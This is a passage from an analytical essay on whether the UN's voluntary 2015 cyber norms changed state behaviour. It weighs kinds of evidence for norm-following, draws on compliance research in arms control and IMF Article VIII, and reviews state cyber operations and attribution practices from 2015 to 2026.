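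Her main example is due diligence, a state's duty not to let others use its territory to harm another state. Germany and most of the EU regard this as binding customary law, but the United States and Britain do not. The 2015 experts put it on the voluntary list, which governments that deny the duty can now cite. The demotion was only partial, because the report's section on international law also mentioned states' responsibility for their territory.

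Tikk also worried that norm diplomacy might divert effort from national resilience, public awareness and routine security. She posed this as a question, which is hard to answer without knowing what officials would otherwise have done. The complaint is familiar in other fields. After talks on a plastics treaty collapsed in 2025, two scholars of environmental agreements used the phrase "institutional paralysis" to describe a pattern of many meetings and decisions with little real effect, according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* (2025).

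There is little evidence that talks on cyberspace displaced action. The United States indicted Chinese officers in 2014 while the UN process was under way. Grigsby (2017) reported in *The Year in Review* that after the talks collapsed in 2017, American officials became less interested in new norms than in working with allies to punish violations of existing ones. These officials were enforcing norms that the groups had written, although a sceptic could say that the collapse freed them to act.

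Some American hawks worry that cyber norms hold back the United States while its adversaries plant weapons in American networks. One commentator in The Cipher Brief called the norms "especially naïve" and compared them to expecting states to leave airspace unmilitarised after the invention of aircraft. This worry is hard to reconcile with the other sceptics' claim that the reports changed little, because norms can hold back the United States only if they change what it does.

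### What talking is worth

The expert groups may be worth keeping even if they restrain no state. Lewis, despite his criticism, writes that the working group "kept the ball in play" and brought in more players, and that this may be its most valuable contribution. Tikk and Kerttunen refuse to call the 2017 group a failure because its deadlock exposed how fragile the earlier agreements were and where each government stood, which a vaguer consensus report would have hidden. The Strategist's *Controlling cyber conflict* argues that the breakdown did not end the process, since norms that begin among like-minded states can attract others later.

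The value of these talks depends on which states are talking to each other. Lewis points out that the leading cyber adversaries have held no regular security dialogue in over a decade, and he does not consider the new Global Mechanism a substitute for one. He fears it will come to resemble the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, which he calls famous for its inaction. Grigsby, however, noted in 2017 that the committee had led to at least four treaties, and he expected Washington to oppose a cyber version for that reason. Both descriptions are fair, because the treaties date from the committee's first decades. A standing forum can be inactive for years and still be useful when governments want an agreement, although there is no guarantee that they will.

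### Rivalry or format

Grigsby described two explanations for the 2017 collapse. One is that the experts had agreed on about 95 percent of the report when Cuba refused at the last moment. The other is that China, Russia and the United States saw conflict in cyberspace too differently for any text to satisfy them all. The next group had no Cuban member and reached consensus, but it left the disputed question about the law of armed conflict for further study, so the second explanation looks stronger.

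Sceptics who blame rivalry between states expect little from redesigning the groups. Henriksen thinks the breakdown was fairly predictable because governments' interests were too far apart for them to agree on anything but the most basic legal points. Brent, in *Geopolitics keeps overruling cyber norms, so what’s the alternative*, argues that governments now routinely build cyber weapons into their strategies. The Internet Governance Project goes further and blames the system of sovereign states itself, so it looks to private actors and new transnational institutions for enforceable rules.

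Others find faults that could be fixed. Meyer complained in 2018 that governments fill the expert groups with serving foreign ministry officials, who repeat national positions. He now wants states to review one another's compliance, as they do for human rights at the UN. Soesanto and D'Incau would build rules from the bottom up, through national practice and declared red lines. Tikk and Kerttunen suspect that the cyber groups became harder to manage when they grew from 15 members to 25. Lewis expects no progress for several years, but he still proposes a norm against planting disruptive malware in other countries' infrastructure in peacetime.

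### Evidence that would bear the sceptics out

Sceptics can accept that governments created offices, passed laws and made accusations after 2015. They must show that most of this would have happened anyway, because of the attacks, domestic politics or EU legislation. If they are right, governments should have accused rivals rather than allies, and the states with the strongest cyber forces should have kept up the operations the norms forbid. Where those states held back, fear of retaliation or a lack of military need should explain it at least as well as the norm does. One well-documented exception to this pattern would count heavily against the sceptics.

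The charge that reports substitute for action is true only if some government delayed sanctions, defensive spending or a treaty because a group was meeting, or used a voluntary norm to escape a legal duty.

The expert groups on space and autonomous weapons can help separate the two explanations. If rivalry is the cause, there too the major powers should have accepted only what required no concessions from them, however the group was designed. If the format is the cause, some groups with better mandates or better-chosen members should have changed more, even with the same rivals taking part.

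## What would show that a state follows a norm

Supporters and sceptics of the UN expert groups agree on many of the facts but disagree about which of them show that a norm matters. Settling this requires deciding how much weight to give each kind of evidence, and finding a way to tell whether a state behaves well because of a norm or would have done so anyway.

### Four kinds of evidence

Endorsement means that a state says it accepts a norm. This is weak evidence that the state follows the norm, because a delegation can endorse a voluntary text just by staying silent. An insincere endorsement can still embarrass a government, as the Soviet Union found after Helsinki, but then the evidence is what the government does afterwards.

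Implementation means that a state changes its laws, institutions or procedures to match a norm. It takes money, officials' time and sometimes a vote in parliament, so it is better evidence of a government's intentions than a speech at the UN. But governments can relabel older policies as implementation, and they tend to start with the norms they like. An agency that protects a country's own hospitals does not restrict the military unit that attacks hospitals in other countries.

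A state invokes a norm when it cites the norm to accuse another state or defend itself. Invocation is usually better evidence than implementation, because it concerns the conduct at issue and because an accuser invites questions about its own record. This ranking isn't firm, since accusing a rival for the tenth time is easier than passing a law, though accusing an ally may be much harder.

Restraint means that a state, because of a norm, does not do something it could and otherwise would have done. It is the strongest evidence that a state follows a norm and the hardest to find, because a researcher has to show that the state was able to act and would have done so without the norm. For example, a country with no offensive hackers does not show restraint when it leaves its neighbour's power grid alone.

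### Compliance and effect

Most research on international rules measures compliance, which is conduct that matches the rule. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, distinguishes this from effectiveness, the degree to which a rule brings about the desired changes in behaviour. He warns that high compliance can be a sign of low effectiveness. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set quotas that roughly matched what the industry wanted to catch. By official figures, countries kept within them almost perfectly, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high, as Chayes and Chayes (1993) note in *On Compliance*.

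A state can also comply by accident. When the economies of the former Soviet states collapsed, pollution fell, and their governments complied perfectly with many environmental treaties without doing anything to comply.

The effect of an expert group's report is therefore a difference between two probabilities:

*effect = chance that a state's conduct matches the norm with the report − chance that it would have matched without the report*

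Researchers can estimate how likely the conduct is with the report by counting cases, at least when they can observe the conduct. Because they can't observe what states would have done without the report, they have to infer that likelihood from evidence such as earlier behaviour or the behaviour of similar states.

Many states can comply with a norm even if it has little effect on them. Suppose that 50 of the UN's 193 member states can mount a serious cyber-attack on another country's power grid, and 4 of them do so after a UN report recommends against it. Then 189 of the 193 states comply, or 98 percent. This makes the report look more effective than it was, because 143 of those states could not have attacked anyway. Among the 50 capable states, 46 comply, or 92 percent.

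The 46 might have abstained even without a report, because they had no dispute worth the trouble or feared retaliation. Compliance among capable states would then have been 92 percent either way, and the report would have had no effect. The table varies these invented numbers.

| Capable states that attack with the report | Capable states that would have attacked without it | Compliance among the 50 | Effect |
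|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 92% | None |
| 4 | 14 | 92% | +20 percentage points |
| 4 | 2 | 92% | −4 percentage points |
| 20 | 40 | 60% | +40 percentage points |

A report can have a 92 percent compliance rate whether it is useless, valuable or harmful. A report could do harm if, as Tikk feared, it let governments treat a legal duty as optional. The report with the lowest compliance did the most good, because without it 40 of the 50 states would have attacked.

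### When violations seem to rise

So far the example assumes that everyone knows who attacked. Suppose instead that 12 of the 50 capable states attack in the years before the report, and investigators identify a quarter of them, or 3. A decade later the norm has persuaded some governments and only 8 states attack, but investigators have become much better at identifying attackers and catch three quarters of them, or 6.

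The number of known violators has doubled, while the real number has fallen by a third. Judging by the public record, compliance among capable states fell from 94 to 88 percent, but it actually rose from 76 to 84 percent.

Poor detection can also make compliance with a rule look higher than it is. Evidence emerged long afterwards that the Soviet Union had systematically falsified its whale catches, so even the nearly perfect compliance recorded under the whaling treaties was partly false. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom 1996) describes similar cheating under the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of warships between the world wars. The Japanese battleship Yamato was 95 percent heavier than Japan had announced. According to a historian cited in the paper, the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations.

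Some treaties make compliance easier to check by funding inspections. Dai, who studies how treaty bodies learn about compliance, notes that the system behind the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty includes both routine and special inspections. The voluntary cyber norms have nothing comparable, so researchers depend on security companies, journalists and governments, all of whom choose what to publish.

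Better detection may change how states behave as well as how many violations are recorded. Chayes and Chayes think a high chance of discovery deters a government considering a violation, whether or not sanctions are likely. Downs and his colleagues reply that discovery matters mainly because of the reaction it provokes.

### Do states comply, or promise only what suits them?

Lawyers often repeat Louis Henkin's remark that nearly every nation keeps nearly all of its legal obligations nearly all the time. Chayes and Chayes agree that states generally tend to comply, but they call this an assumption because the overall level of compliance "cannot be empirically verified". They ask how one would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

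They give three reasons for the assumption. Following a rule saves officials from recalculating costs and benefits every time. Governments spend years shaping treaties, so the result usually reflects their interests to some degree. And officials, like other people, feel that they ought to obey the law, which makes it hard for someone in a ministry to argue for open violation.

On this view most lapses are not deliberate. Some come from ambiguous wording. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences allowed certain radars only on the "periphery" of a country. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, and it was debatable whether this broke the rule. Other lapses come from weak capacity, since a government that promises to cut sulphur dioxide must regulate every power station and car. Others occur because social and economic change takes time. The remedies are therefore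 clearer rules, technical help and more openness, with little use of punishment.

This account fits parts of the UN record well. A government without trained investigators may be unable to stop criminals from using its networks, even if it sincerely accepted the norm on attacks from its territory. The account fits less well where a state's own intelligence service does the hacking.

Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but dispute what one can learn from it. They explain why with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cutting music budgets does any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without noticing that her own orchestras now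 play easier pieces.

States also choose which commitments to accept. Downs and his colleagues argue that most treaties require only modest departures from what governments would have done anyway, and that this explains both the good compliance and the lack of punishment. They call the size of that departure the "depth of cooperation". The 1972 agreement between Washington and Moscow on nuclear missiles froze the number of long-range land-based launchers at existing levels. Its successor, SALT II, would have let each side's nuclear weapons increase by 50 to 70 percent. Most cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before governments ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them.

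They also argue that deeper promises need stronger enforcement, because a state gains more by cheating on them. In their illustrative model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without an agreement. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5 percent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent.

The evidence for this is good but not conclusive. Downs and his colleagues admit that their estimates of what states would have done without a treaty are crude, since they rely on existing levels or recent trends. They also admit that several arms treaties from the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without much enforcement. The Soviet Union was collapsing at the time, so nobody knows what it would have built without the treaties.

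The orchestra problem is probably worse in a UN expert group than in an ordinary treaty negotiation, because any member can block a sentence it does not intend to follow. We should therefore expect high compliance with such a text even if it has no effect. Chayes and Chayes would answer that a weak first agreement may be the start of more serious attention to a problem. That is possible, but testing it requires evidence of what states do later, beyond their compliance with the weak agreement.

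### What thirty years of currency data could settle

Researchers have tested the same argument more exactly in international finance. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) can choose to accept Article VIII of its founding treaty, which forbids them to restrict payments for imports and other current transactions. Acceptance is permanent. The IMF publishes which countries impose restrictions, so researchers can compare those that accepted the rule with those that had not.

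Simmons (2000) studied 133 countries in *International Law and State Behavior*. After allowing for economic conditions, she estimated that a country had an 87 percent chance of restricting payments if it had not accepted the IMF's Article VIII commitment against doing so, and a 69 percent chance if it had. The commitment made the most difference, about 27 percentage points, two years after a country had lifted its restrictions, and almost none after six. Because the IMF rarely punished countries, she thinks governments complied to protect their reputation with investors and traders.

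von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, looked at the same countries and noticed when their behaviour changed. Among those that eventually accepted Article VIII, the share with restrictions fell sharply, from 70 to 31 percent, beginning about four years before they signed. The IMF generally encouraged countries to sign only after they had cut their restrictions. Countries that would sign one day also behaved differently from those that never did, even long beforehand.

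She compares this to a drug trial in which patients decide for themselves whether to take the medicine. The sick take it and the healthy don't, so comparing the two groups is a poor test of the drug. A government's commitment to liberal economics might likewise lead it both to sign the treaty and to leave payments unrestricted, and no data set records that commitment directly. She used a statistical model that accounts for such hidden traits and concluded that the treaty itself did little to constrain states, beyond the effect of whatever had led them to sign.

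Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, object that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A government that signs intending to comply may later be tempted to break the treaty in a crisis it did not foresee, and the reputation it staked by signing may then hold it back. They add that good behaviour before signing could itself be an effect of the treaty, if governments improve their policies in order to join.

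They also put von Stein's estimate at 13 percentage points and Simmons's at 27, and trace most of the gap to technical choices, especially how each model handles the time since a country's last restriction. Removing only von Stein's correction for hidden traits raised the estimate for a country one year past its last restriction from 13 points to 16. They then compared countries that had signed with very similar countries that had not, and found an effect close to Simmons's original estimate.

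Simmons and Hopkins make the stronger case that the treaty constrains states, since even the lower estimate of its effect is above zero. Von Stein's warning about timing still holds, because without her check a reader could easily credit the treaty with changes that came before it.

Capable researchers' estimates of Article VIII's effect differed by a factor of two, even with three decades of published data and a clear yes-or-no rule. Article VIII also had advantages that UN norms lack. It is binding, the IMF reports on compliance, and investors can move their money when a government breaks its commitment. The data on cyber operations are so much poorer that nobody can responsibly put a percentage on the effect of the norms.

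### Looking for restraint in secret

Researchers can still look for patterns that would be surprising if a norm had no effect. If a report changed conduct, the change should come after governments knew what the text would contain, and it should break with the existing trend. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* uses an interrupted time series, which compares data from before and after an event to detect such a break. It separates the effect of adopting the treaty from the effect of the tobacco measures the treaty recommends. Researchers would similarly want to separate the effect of a UN norm from that of the good security advice that accompanies it.

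The timing of a state's conduct is weaker evidence that it follows a norm when the conduct is secret. An intrusion revealed in 2020 may have begun in 2014, so researchers must date it by when it happened. Timing also may not separate the effects of events that occur together. The eleven norms and the agreement between the United States and China on commercial hacking both date from 2015, so a fall in Chinese espionage soon afterwards would not show which of the two mattered.

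A reversal that requires a sacrifice is more persuasive. Chayes and Chayes mention a survey of two hundred years of American foreign relations in which the political scientist Robert Keohane found only forty theoretically interesting cases of a commitment inconvenient enough to raise a serious question of whether to keep it. Researchers can learn far more from those cases than from the thousands of days on which keeping a promise was easy. The equivalent for a UN norm would be a government that cancelled a working weapon, called off a planned operation or stopped tests it had been conducting. Researchers would still have to rule out a tight budget, a faulty weapon or fear of retaliation as the reason.

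To show that a norm influenced a state's decision, researchers need to know how officials reached it, and such evidence tends to come late. Robert Kennedy wrote in his memoir of the Cuban Missile Crisis that a vote by the Organization of American States gave the naval quarantine of Cuba its legal basis. Chayes and Chayes believe the need for that vote contributed to the president's decision to start with a quarantine instead of an air strike, though they think it would be foolish to claim that law determined his choice.

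Some restraint may never become visible. In the 1980s Congress insisted that the Reagan administration keep its space-based missile defence tests within the traditional reading of the 1972 treaty. The Pentagon created a legal unit that checked each proposed test against detailed, classified rules. The unit approved tests of devices that could not work as real missile defences, often because of power limits or design features that outsiders could not necessarily observe. A Soviet analyst watching those tests could not have told whether lawyers were restraining the programme. A cyber command may likewise be restraining itself even if outsiders find no evidence of it.

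The last kind of evidence is a difference between states that accepted a norm and states that did not. Every UN member accepted the cyber norms, so researchers cannot make this comparison for them, but they can compare kinds of conduct instead. The norms discourage damage to critical infrastructure but not ordinary espionage. If the same states kept spying at the old rate but attacked fewer power grids, a general improvement in relations would not easily explain the drop in attacks, though a loss of interest in power grids might.

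Where only some governments have made a pledge, as with certain commitments on space, researchers can compare them directly with governments that have not. The comparison is informative only if governments in both groups had the means and a motive to do what the pledge forbids. Researchers would also need to know how the two groups behaved before anyone made the pledge, because the governments most willing to renounce a weapon are often those that never planned to use it.

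## Whether conduct in cyberspace changed after the 2015 norms

Cyberspace is the best of the three subjects for testing whether an expert group's report changed behaviour, because the norms are more than a decade old, every government has accepted them, and security companies investigate who attacked whom. Most of the public record concerns attacks on critical infrastructure, meaning power grids, water systems, hospitals and other services a society depends on.

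### What the norms ask for

The full list appears in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field* (2015). In plain words, it asks states to:

- (a) cooperate on measures that keep networks stable and secure;
- (b) weigh all the relevant information about an incident, including how hard it is to identify the attacker;
- (c) not knowingly let anyone use their territory for internationally wrongful acts;
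- (d) share information and help one another prosecute criminals and terrorists;
- (e) respect human rights online, including privacy and free expression;
- (f) not carry out or knowingly support activity that breaches international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public;
- (g) protect their own critical infrastructure;
- (h) answer reasonable requests for help when another state's infrastructure is under attack;
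- (i) secure the supply chain for computer products and try to stop the spread of malicious tools;
- (j) encourage people to report software flaws responsibly;
- (k) not harm another state's emergency response teams, which are the technicians who deal with cyber incidents, or use their own teams to attack others.

Of the eleven norms in the 2015 report, only (c), (f) and (k) are mainly prohibitions. Under the others, governments should protect, cooperate and share information. Norm (f) prohibits intentionally damaging critical infrastructure only when doing so breaches international law. The report's summary omits that condition, so a diplomat who read only the summary would think the ban was absolute.

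The 2021 expert group kept the 2015 wording and explained it in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021). The group expected a government that learns of a wrongful operation from its territory to take feasible steps to stop it, but not to monitor all the traffic on its networks. The victim should notify that government, which should at least acknowledge the message. An attack launched from a country's territory does not by itself make that country's government responsible.

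The 2021 experts left each state to decide which infrastructure it considers critical, with examples ranging from hospitals and water to elections. They also encouraged governments to adopt laws and oversight so that any of their own operations that might affect another country's infrastructure respect the norm. This is about as close as the experts came to addressing the military and intelligence units that carry out such operations.

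### Attacks on infrastructure

On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' report. The same day, hackers broke into the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 230,000 people for one to six hours. A year later a second attack blacked out roughly a fifth of Kyiv for an hour.

Ukraine blamed Russia, whose expert had agreed to the norms that June, for the December 2015 attack on its power grid. Other governments took much longer to blame Russia publicly. Britain named the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, in February 2020, and the United States charged six GRU officers that October. The American charges relied on criminal law and did not depend on the norm against damaging critical infrastructure.

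In June 2017 the same GRU unit hid destructive software, NotPetya, in an update to a Ukrainian tax program. The software spread through company networks around the world and stopped ships and drug production. The White House later put the damage at about $10 billion. In February 2018 Britain accused Russia of disregarding Ukrainian sovereignty, and the White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate". Neither statement mentioned the UN norms, although NotPetya was probably the clearest case for citing them up to then.

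Governments had begun to cite the 2015 norms by 2022. An hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine that February, an attack on the satellite company Viasat disabled tens of thousands of modems, many of them Ukrainian. It also cut off remote control of 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. In May the EU, Britain and the United States blamed Russia, and the EU said Russia's behaviour was contrary to expectations that all UN members, including Russia, had set. It's less clear that the attack broke norm (f), because Ukraine's armed forces used the network, and an attack on military communications during a war can be lawful.

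The norm fits Albania's case better. In July 2022 hackers took Albanian government websites and online public services offline. Albania blamed Iran and in September became the first state to break off diplomatic relations over a cyber-attack. The United States imposed sanctions on Iran's intelligence ministry. The White House said Iran had disregarded norms of peacetime behaviour, including the one against damaging infrastructure that serves the public. It noted that Albania considered the networks critical, and it repeated almost word for word the 2021 experts' warning about "cascading domestic, regional and global effects". Iran denied responsibility. Days after Albania broke off relations, hackers hit its border-control system, and Albania blamed Iran again.

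The operations American officials have feared most have not yet damaged anything. In February 2024 US agencies reported that Chinese state hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, had entered the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water companies. The agencies believed the hackers were preparing to disrupt these services in a future crisis and had kept access to some victims for at least five years. China denied this and said the Americans had invented the story. According to The Wall Street Journal, Chinese officials made remarks at a private meeting in December 2024 that the Americans present took as an indirect admission of the hacking and linked to American support for Taiwan.

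Norm (f) covers activity that "damages" infrastructure or "impairs" its use. Hackers who have gained access to infrastructure but not yet disrupted it have arguably done neither, so China could in principle admit to such intrusions and still say that it had complied. It denied the accusation instead, which mildly supports the view that the norm sets a standard, though governments seldom admit to intelligence operations of any kind.

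### The cases of 2025 and 2026

Russian-linked hackers have since turned to attacking infrastructure in Europe. *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) describes how hackers took control of a hydropower dam in western Norway in April 2025 and released water for several hours before anyone noticed, though nobody was hurt. The head of Norway's security police blamed pro-Russian hackers that August, more as a security warning than as an accusation of breaking norms. In late December, an attack flooded the French postal service with traffic and interrupted its parcel tracking and online banking in the busiest weeks of the year.

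On 29 December 2025 attackers targeted many small energy installations across Poland at once, but the Polish authorities stopped them before they harmed the grid. Rottinger and colleagues link the operation to Sandworm, security researchers' name for the GRU unit behind the Ukrainian blackouts, and call it the first large coordinated attack on dispersed energy sites. If that link is correct, the unit that attacked a power grid on the day the Assembly endorsed the norms was still attacking power grids ten years later.

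Zettl-Schabath, Rottinger and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Conflict Briefing Q2 2026*, trace thirteen incidents in the second quarter of 2026 to Iran, more than to any other country. The United States and its allies had begun military operations against Iran on 28 February. Handala Hack, a group that they connect to the Iranian government, was behind more than half of the incidents. It had earlier paralysed much of the network of Stryker, an American medical technology company. In June it stole and published customer data from a Californian water utility.

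Handala said it could have disrupted the water supply but had decided not to for the time being. Security experts found no evidence that the group had ever reached the equipment that controls the water, and its threat to act later suggests it was not following a norm. American agencies also warned operators about attacks on industrial controls and fuel-tank gauges, though Washington has not officially blamed Iran for the tank attacks. Because these events took place during a war, the dispute would probably depend on humanitarian law, which the UN groups left largely unresolved.

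No public account describes a government cancelling an attack on infrastructure because of the 2015 norm. The best-known cancellation of a cyber operation came in 2003. The New York Times reported six years later that the Bush administration had dropped a plan to freeze Saddam Hussein's bank accounts because officials feared the damage would spread through the world's financial system. Such fears are a plausible reason for much of the restraint that outsiders cannot see, and they would exist without the UN.

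### Territory and emergency teams

The norm that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for cyberattacks had one promising test. In May 2021 a Russian-speaking criminal gang shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US east coast. President Biden said there was no evidence that the Russian government was involved, but that it had some responsibility to deal with the gang. His position was close to what the UN experts were asking of states that month. In June he gave Vladimir Putin a list of sixteen sectors that he wanted hackers to leave alone. In January 2022 Russia arrested fourteen members of another gang, REvil, and said it had acted at the request of the United States.

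Those arrests are some of the better evidence that a government changed its conduct on a subject the norms cover. But the request came from a president who had threatened to respond if Russia did nothing, and the cooperation ended when Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks later. Rottinger and colleagues still describe Russia as a safe haven for cybercriminals.

Few public accusations involve the computer emergency response teams that norm (k) protects. States may follow this norm more faithfully than any other, but they may also have the least reason to break it, because attacking another country's team gives an intelligence service little that it could not get elsewhere. The norm also forbids states from using their own teams for attacks, and outsiders would struggle to detect such use.

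### What the incident data can show

Individual cases might be misleading if attacks had become rarer overall. The fullest public dataset is the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research project led by Heidelberg University that covers politically relevant cyber operations since 2000. Rottinger and colleagues compare its last two full years of data.

| What the repository recorded | 2024 | 2025 |
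|---|---|---|
| Operations against targets in the EU | 211 | 179 |
| EU targets affected by those operations | 357 | 388 |
| Operations against targets elsewhere | 583 | 480 |
| Incidents in EU critical infrastructure | 115 | 87 |
| Share of Russian-attributed operations that included disruption | 55% | 69% |

Attackers reached more targets with fewer operations, largely by breaking into software suppliers and, through them, those suppliers' customers. The fall in infrastructure incidents may not reflect restraint by states, because the figures include attacks by criminals, who never accepted any UN norm. Among operations attributed to Russia, the share that caused disruption rose.

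The numbers have continued to fall this year. EuRepoC's *Cyber Conflict Briefing* reports that the repository added 187 operations in the first quarter of 2026 and 162 in the second. Operations against the United States did not measurably rise in the first quarter, even though the war with Iran had begun, but Zettl-Schabath and colleagues reported more attacks on American infrastructure in the second.

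None of this can show what happened in 2015. Bund, Rottinger and Zettl-Schabath (2025) explain in *Cyber Conflict Briefing* that the repository began systematically recording operations against critical infrastructure in March 2023, which accounts for part of the higher totals since then. A graph of infrastructure attacks over twenty years would jump in 2023 partly because the researchers changed what they recorded.

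The quarterly totals also count each operation in the quarter when researchers add it to the database, which can be long after it began. A Russian campaign against internet routers that Britain exposed in April 2026 had been running since 2024. American investigators found that the Iranian hackers had been inside Albania's networks for about fourteen months before they attacked. Nobody had publicly named a culprit for 44 percent of the incidents in the second quarter of 2026.

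The data also do not separate attacks on infrastructure from ordinary espionage well enough to compare the two. In its *Threat Landscape Report 2025*, CERT-EU, the cyber emergency team for the EU's own institutions, classed 38 percent of the activity it recorded as "cyberespionage and prepositioning", which it treats as one motive. Prepositioning means gaining access for later use. An intruder who copies a power company's network diagrams may be spying, preparing sabotage or doing both, and the victim often cannot tell which.

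### Accusations that use the norms

Governments have become more willing to accuse one another publicly of cyberattacks. *Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* (2025), a paper from Bar-Ilan University in Israel, argues that this can create norms. It uses EuRepoC data on official attributions from 2000 to 2023 and examines the Albanian case in detail. It describes attribution as a practice that Western countries adopted to mark some conduct as unacceptable, and argues that repeated attributions can add up to a shared practice that holds attackers accountable.

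The Albanian case supports the first half of this argument better than the second. The United States used the UN's wording in its accusation, which shows that the norm gave accusers something to point to, but the attacks on Albania continued. Evidence of accumulation would have to show that later governments copied the accusation and that attackers changed course. The paper claims only that the practice could have this effect.

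Accusing states also differ from one another. Paulus, Rupp and Herpig (2025), in *The Cyber Normative Power of the Factual*, examined 164 official attributions by Australia, Germany, Japan and the United States and found significant variation as well as some convergence. Even close partners can diverge. In a recent case, Dutch intelligence blamed Russia for a campaign against Signal and WhatsApp users, but the German government has not officially named a culprit, although the compromised accounts apparently included those of the president of the Bundestag and two ministers.

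In the EU, attribution remains a national decision, and the Union can accuse a state only if all members agree. Pawlak (2026) notes in *A UN Effect?* that EU members have nonetheless issued joint responses in support of Georgia, Ukraine, Britain and Australia, and that many EU statements refer explicitly to the UN framework. The norms have thus become a regular part of European diplomatic language, which they were not at the time of the NotPetya attack.

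Governments mostly accuse their adversaries of breaking the norms. In December 2023 a group called Predatory Sparrow disabled about 70 percent of Iran's petrol stations. Iran blamed Israel and the United States, and Israeli media have linked the group to Israel. Western governments had condemned Iran for the attack on Albania's government websites, but they made no comparable accusation over the petrol stations, which serve the public at least as directly. They may have lacked proof of who was responsible. Still, the difference fits sceptics' prediction that states would apply the norms only to their rivals.

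RUSI's *The Challenge of Non-Western Cyber Attribution* points to China, Iran, Venezuela and Ethiopia as non-Western governments that now also accuse others of cyber attacks. This is clearer evidence of a spreading practice than of growing agreement on the rules, since governments with competing accounts of the same events can each claim to be the one acting responsibly.

Legal scholars studied a related question in 2018, examining how states had behaved in eleven cases of cyber operations to see whether governments accept the rules in the Tallinn Manual. The manual is a book in which a group of international lawyers set out how they believe existing law applies in cyberspace. The scholars concluded that it was unclear whether states were ready to accept the rules and that governments' interest in legal certainty was uneven. They also thought the growing need for joint responses might make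 the rules more attractive.

The study examined the Tallinn rules, which are scholars' statements about binding law, not the UN norms, which governments wrote themselves and kept voluntary. It may still help explain why governments that accuse others of cyberattacks favor the norms. A government that calls an attack irresponsible does not have to say which law the attack broke, so it does not have to accept a legal theory that others could turn against its own operations.

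### What governments put in place

Implementation is the best-documented part of the record. Pawlak, writing for the Berlin think tank Interface, compared EU law, policy and institutions with each of the eleven norms and found 55 relevant measures. He judges that the EU's framework is probably among the most mature in the world. The strongest match is on protecting infrastructure, where EU law requires organisations in eighteen sectors to report significant incidents and every member state to have a team that handles them.

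Pawlak counted a measure if it served a norm's aims, whether or not anyone had adopted it for that reason, and found that EU texts rarely mention the UN when they set out such duties. His study is therefore useful for judging compliance, but much less useful for judging whether the norms changed conduct. The European Commission proposed the first EU-wide law on network security in February 2013, more than two years before the eleven norms existed. Pawlak allows for this, using the term "alignment" for cases where states that helped to write the norms were projecting their own existing practice onto the world.

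Pawlak found that the EU had put the prohibitions into practice less readily than the norms on what states should do, and he also considers the prohibitions harder to identify. His study leaves out measures taken by national governments, which run the armed forces and intelligence services that the prohibitions are aimed at.

Few governments have publicly documented how they implement the norms. Australia, Canada, Russia, South Korea and Britain have published documents linking their measures to particular norms. Czechia is the only UN member to have published its answers to the UN's voluntary survey, and no EU country has published a full account of all eleven norms.

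The contact directory is easier to credit to the UN, because nobody else was building a global one. The 2015 experts proposed it, and it opened on 9 May 2024. The UN secretariat tests it every six months by messaging the listed officials to see who replies. The working group's last report, *UN OEWG 2021-2025 Final Report* (United Nations, 2025), still urged states to nominate their contacts as soon as possible. A working directory is useful in a crisis, but it does not oblige officials to reply or to tell the truth.

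Progress on the voluntary checklist has been slower. The working group's chair drafted it to help governments carry out the norms, and states attached it to their 2024 annual report. They could not finish it in 2025 and passed it to the Global Mechanism. Russia, Iran and Cuba complained that the talks focused too much on implementation and too little on new rules, while the EU and others wanted existing commitments carried out first.

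The number of national positions on international law has grown more steadily. Fifteen of the 25 states in the 2019–2021 expert group contributed one to an official collection. More than thirty states have now published one, and the African Union and the EU have each adopted a common position. The UN process encouraged this directly by asking for the documents and putting them on its website. In them, governments explain what they think the law requires, and some disagree about basic questions, such as whether breaking into another state's networks violates its sovereignty.

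### The pledge between Washington and Beijing

Three months after the experts finished the norms, the United States and China reached a narrower agreement. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to give its companies a commercial advantage. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. The two governments also welcomed the UN experts' report and set up a ministerial dialogue and a hotline to deal with complaints.

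Apart from any UN report, China was under pressure from the United States to reach an agreement on hacking. The United States had indicted five Chinese military officers in 2014. In April 2015 Obama signed an order allowing sanctions on foreign hackers, and in late August The Washington Post reported that officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies. Xi was due in Washington within weeks, and Beijing sent a senior security official ahead of him to negotiate.

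In June 2016 the American security company FireEye reported that breaches by the Chinese groups it tracked had dropped by about 90 percent in two years. No comparable figure exists for any of the eleven 2015 norms.

The cause of the decline is disputed, partly because FireEye's data show it starting in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge and before the UN experts agreed the 2015 norms. FireEye gave several explanations, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of Chinese hackers and pressure from the US government. It thought that China had moved towards fewer, more skilful operations. CrowdStrike, another security company, reported intrusions against American technology and pharmaceutical firms within weeks of the pledge.

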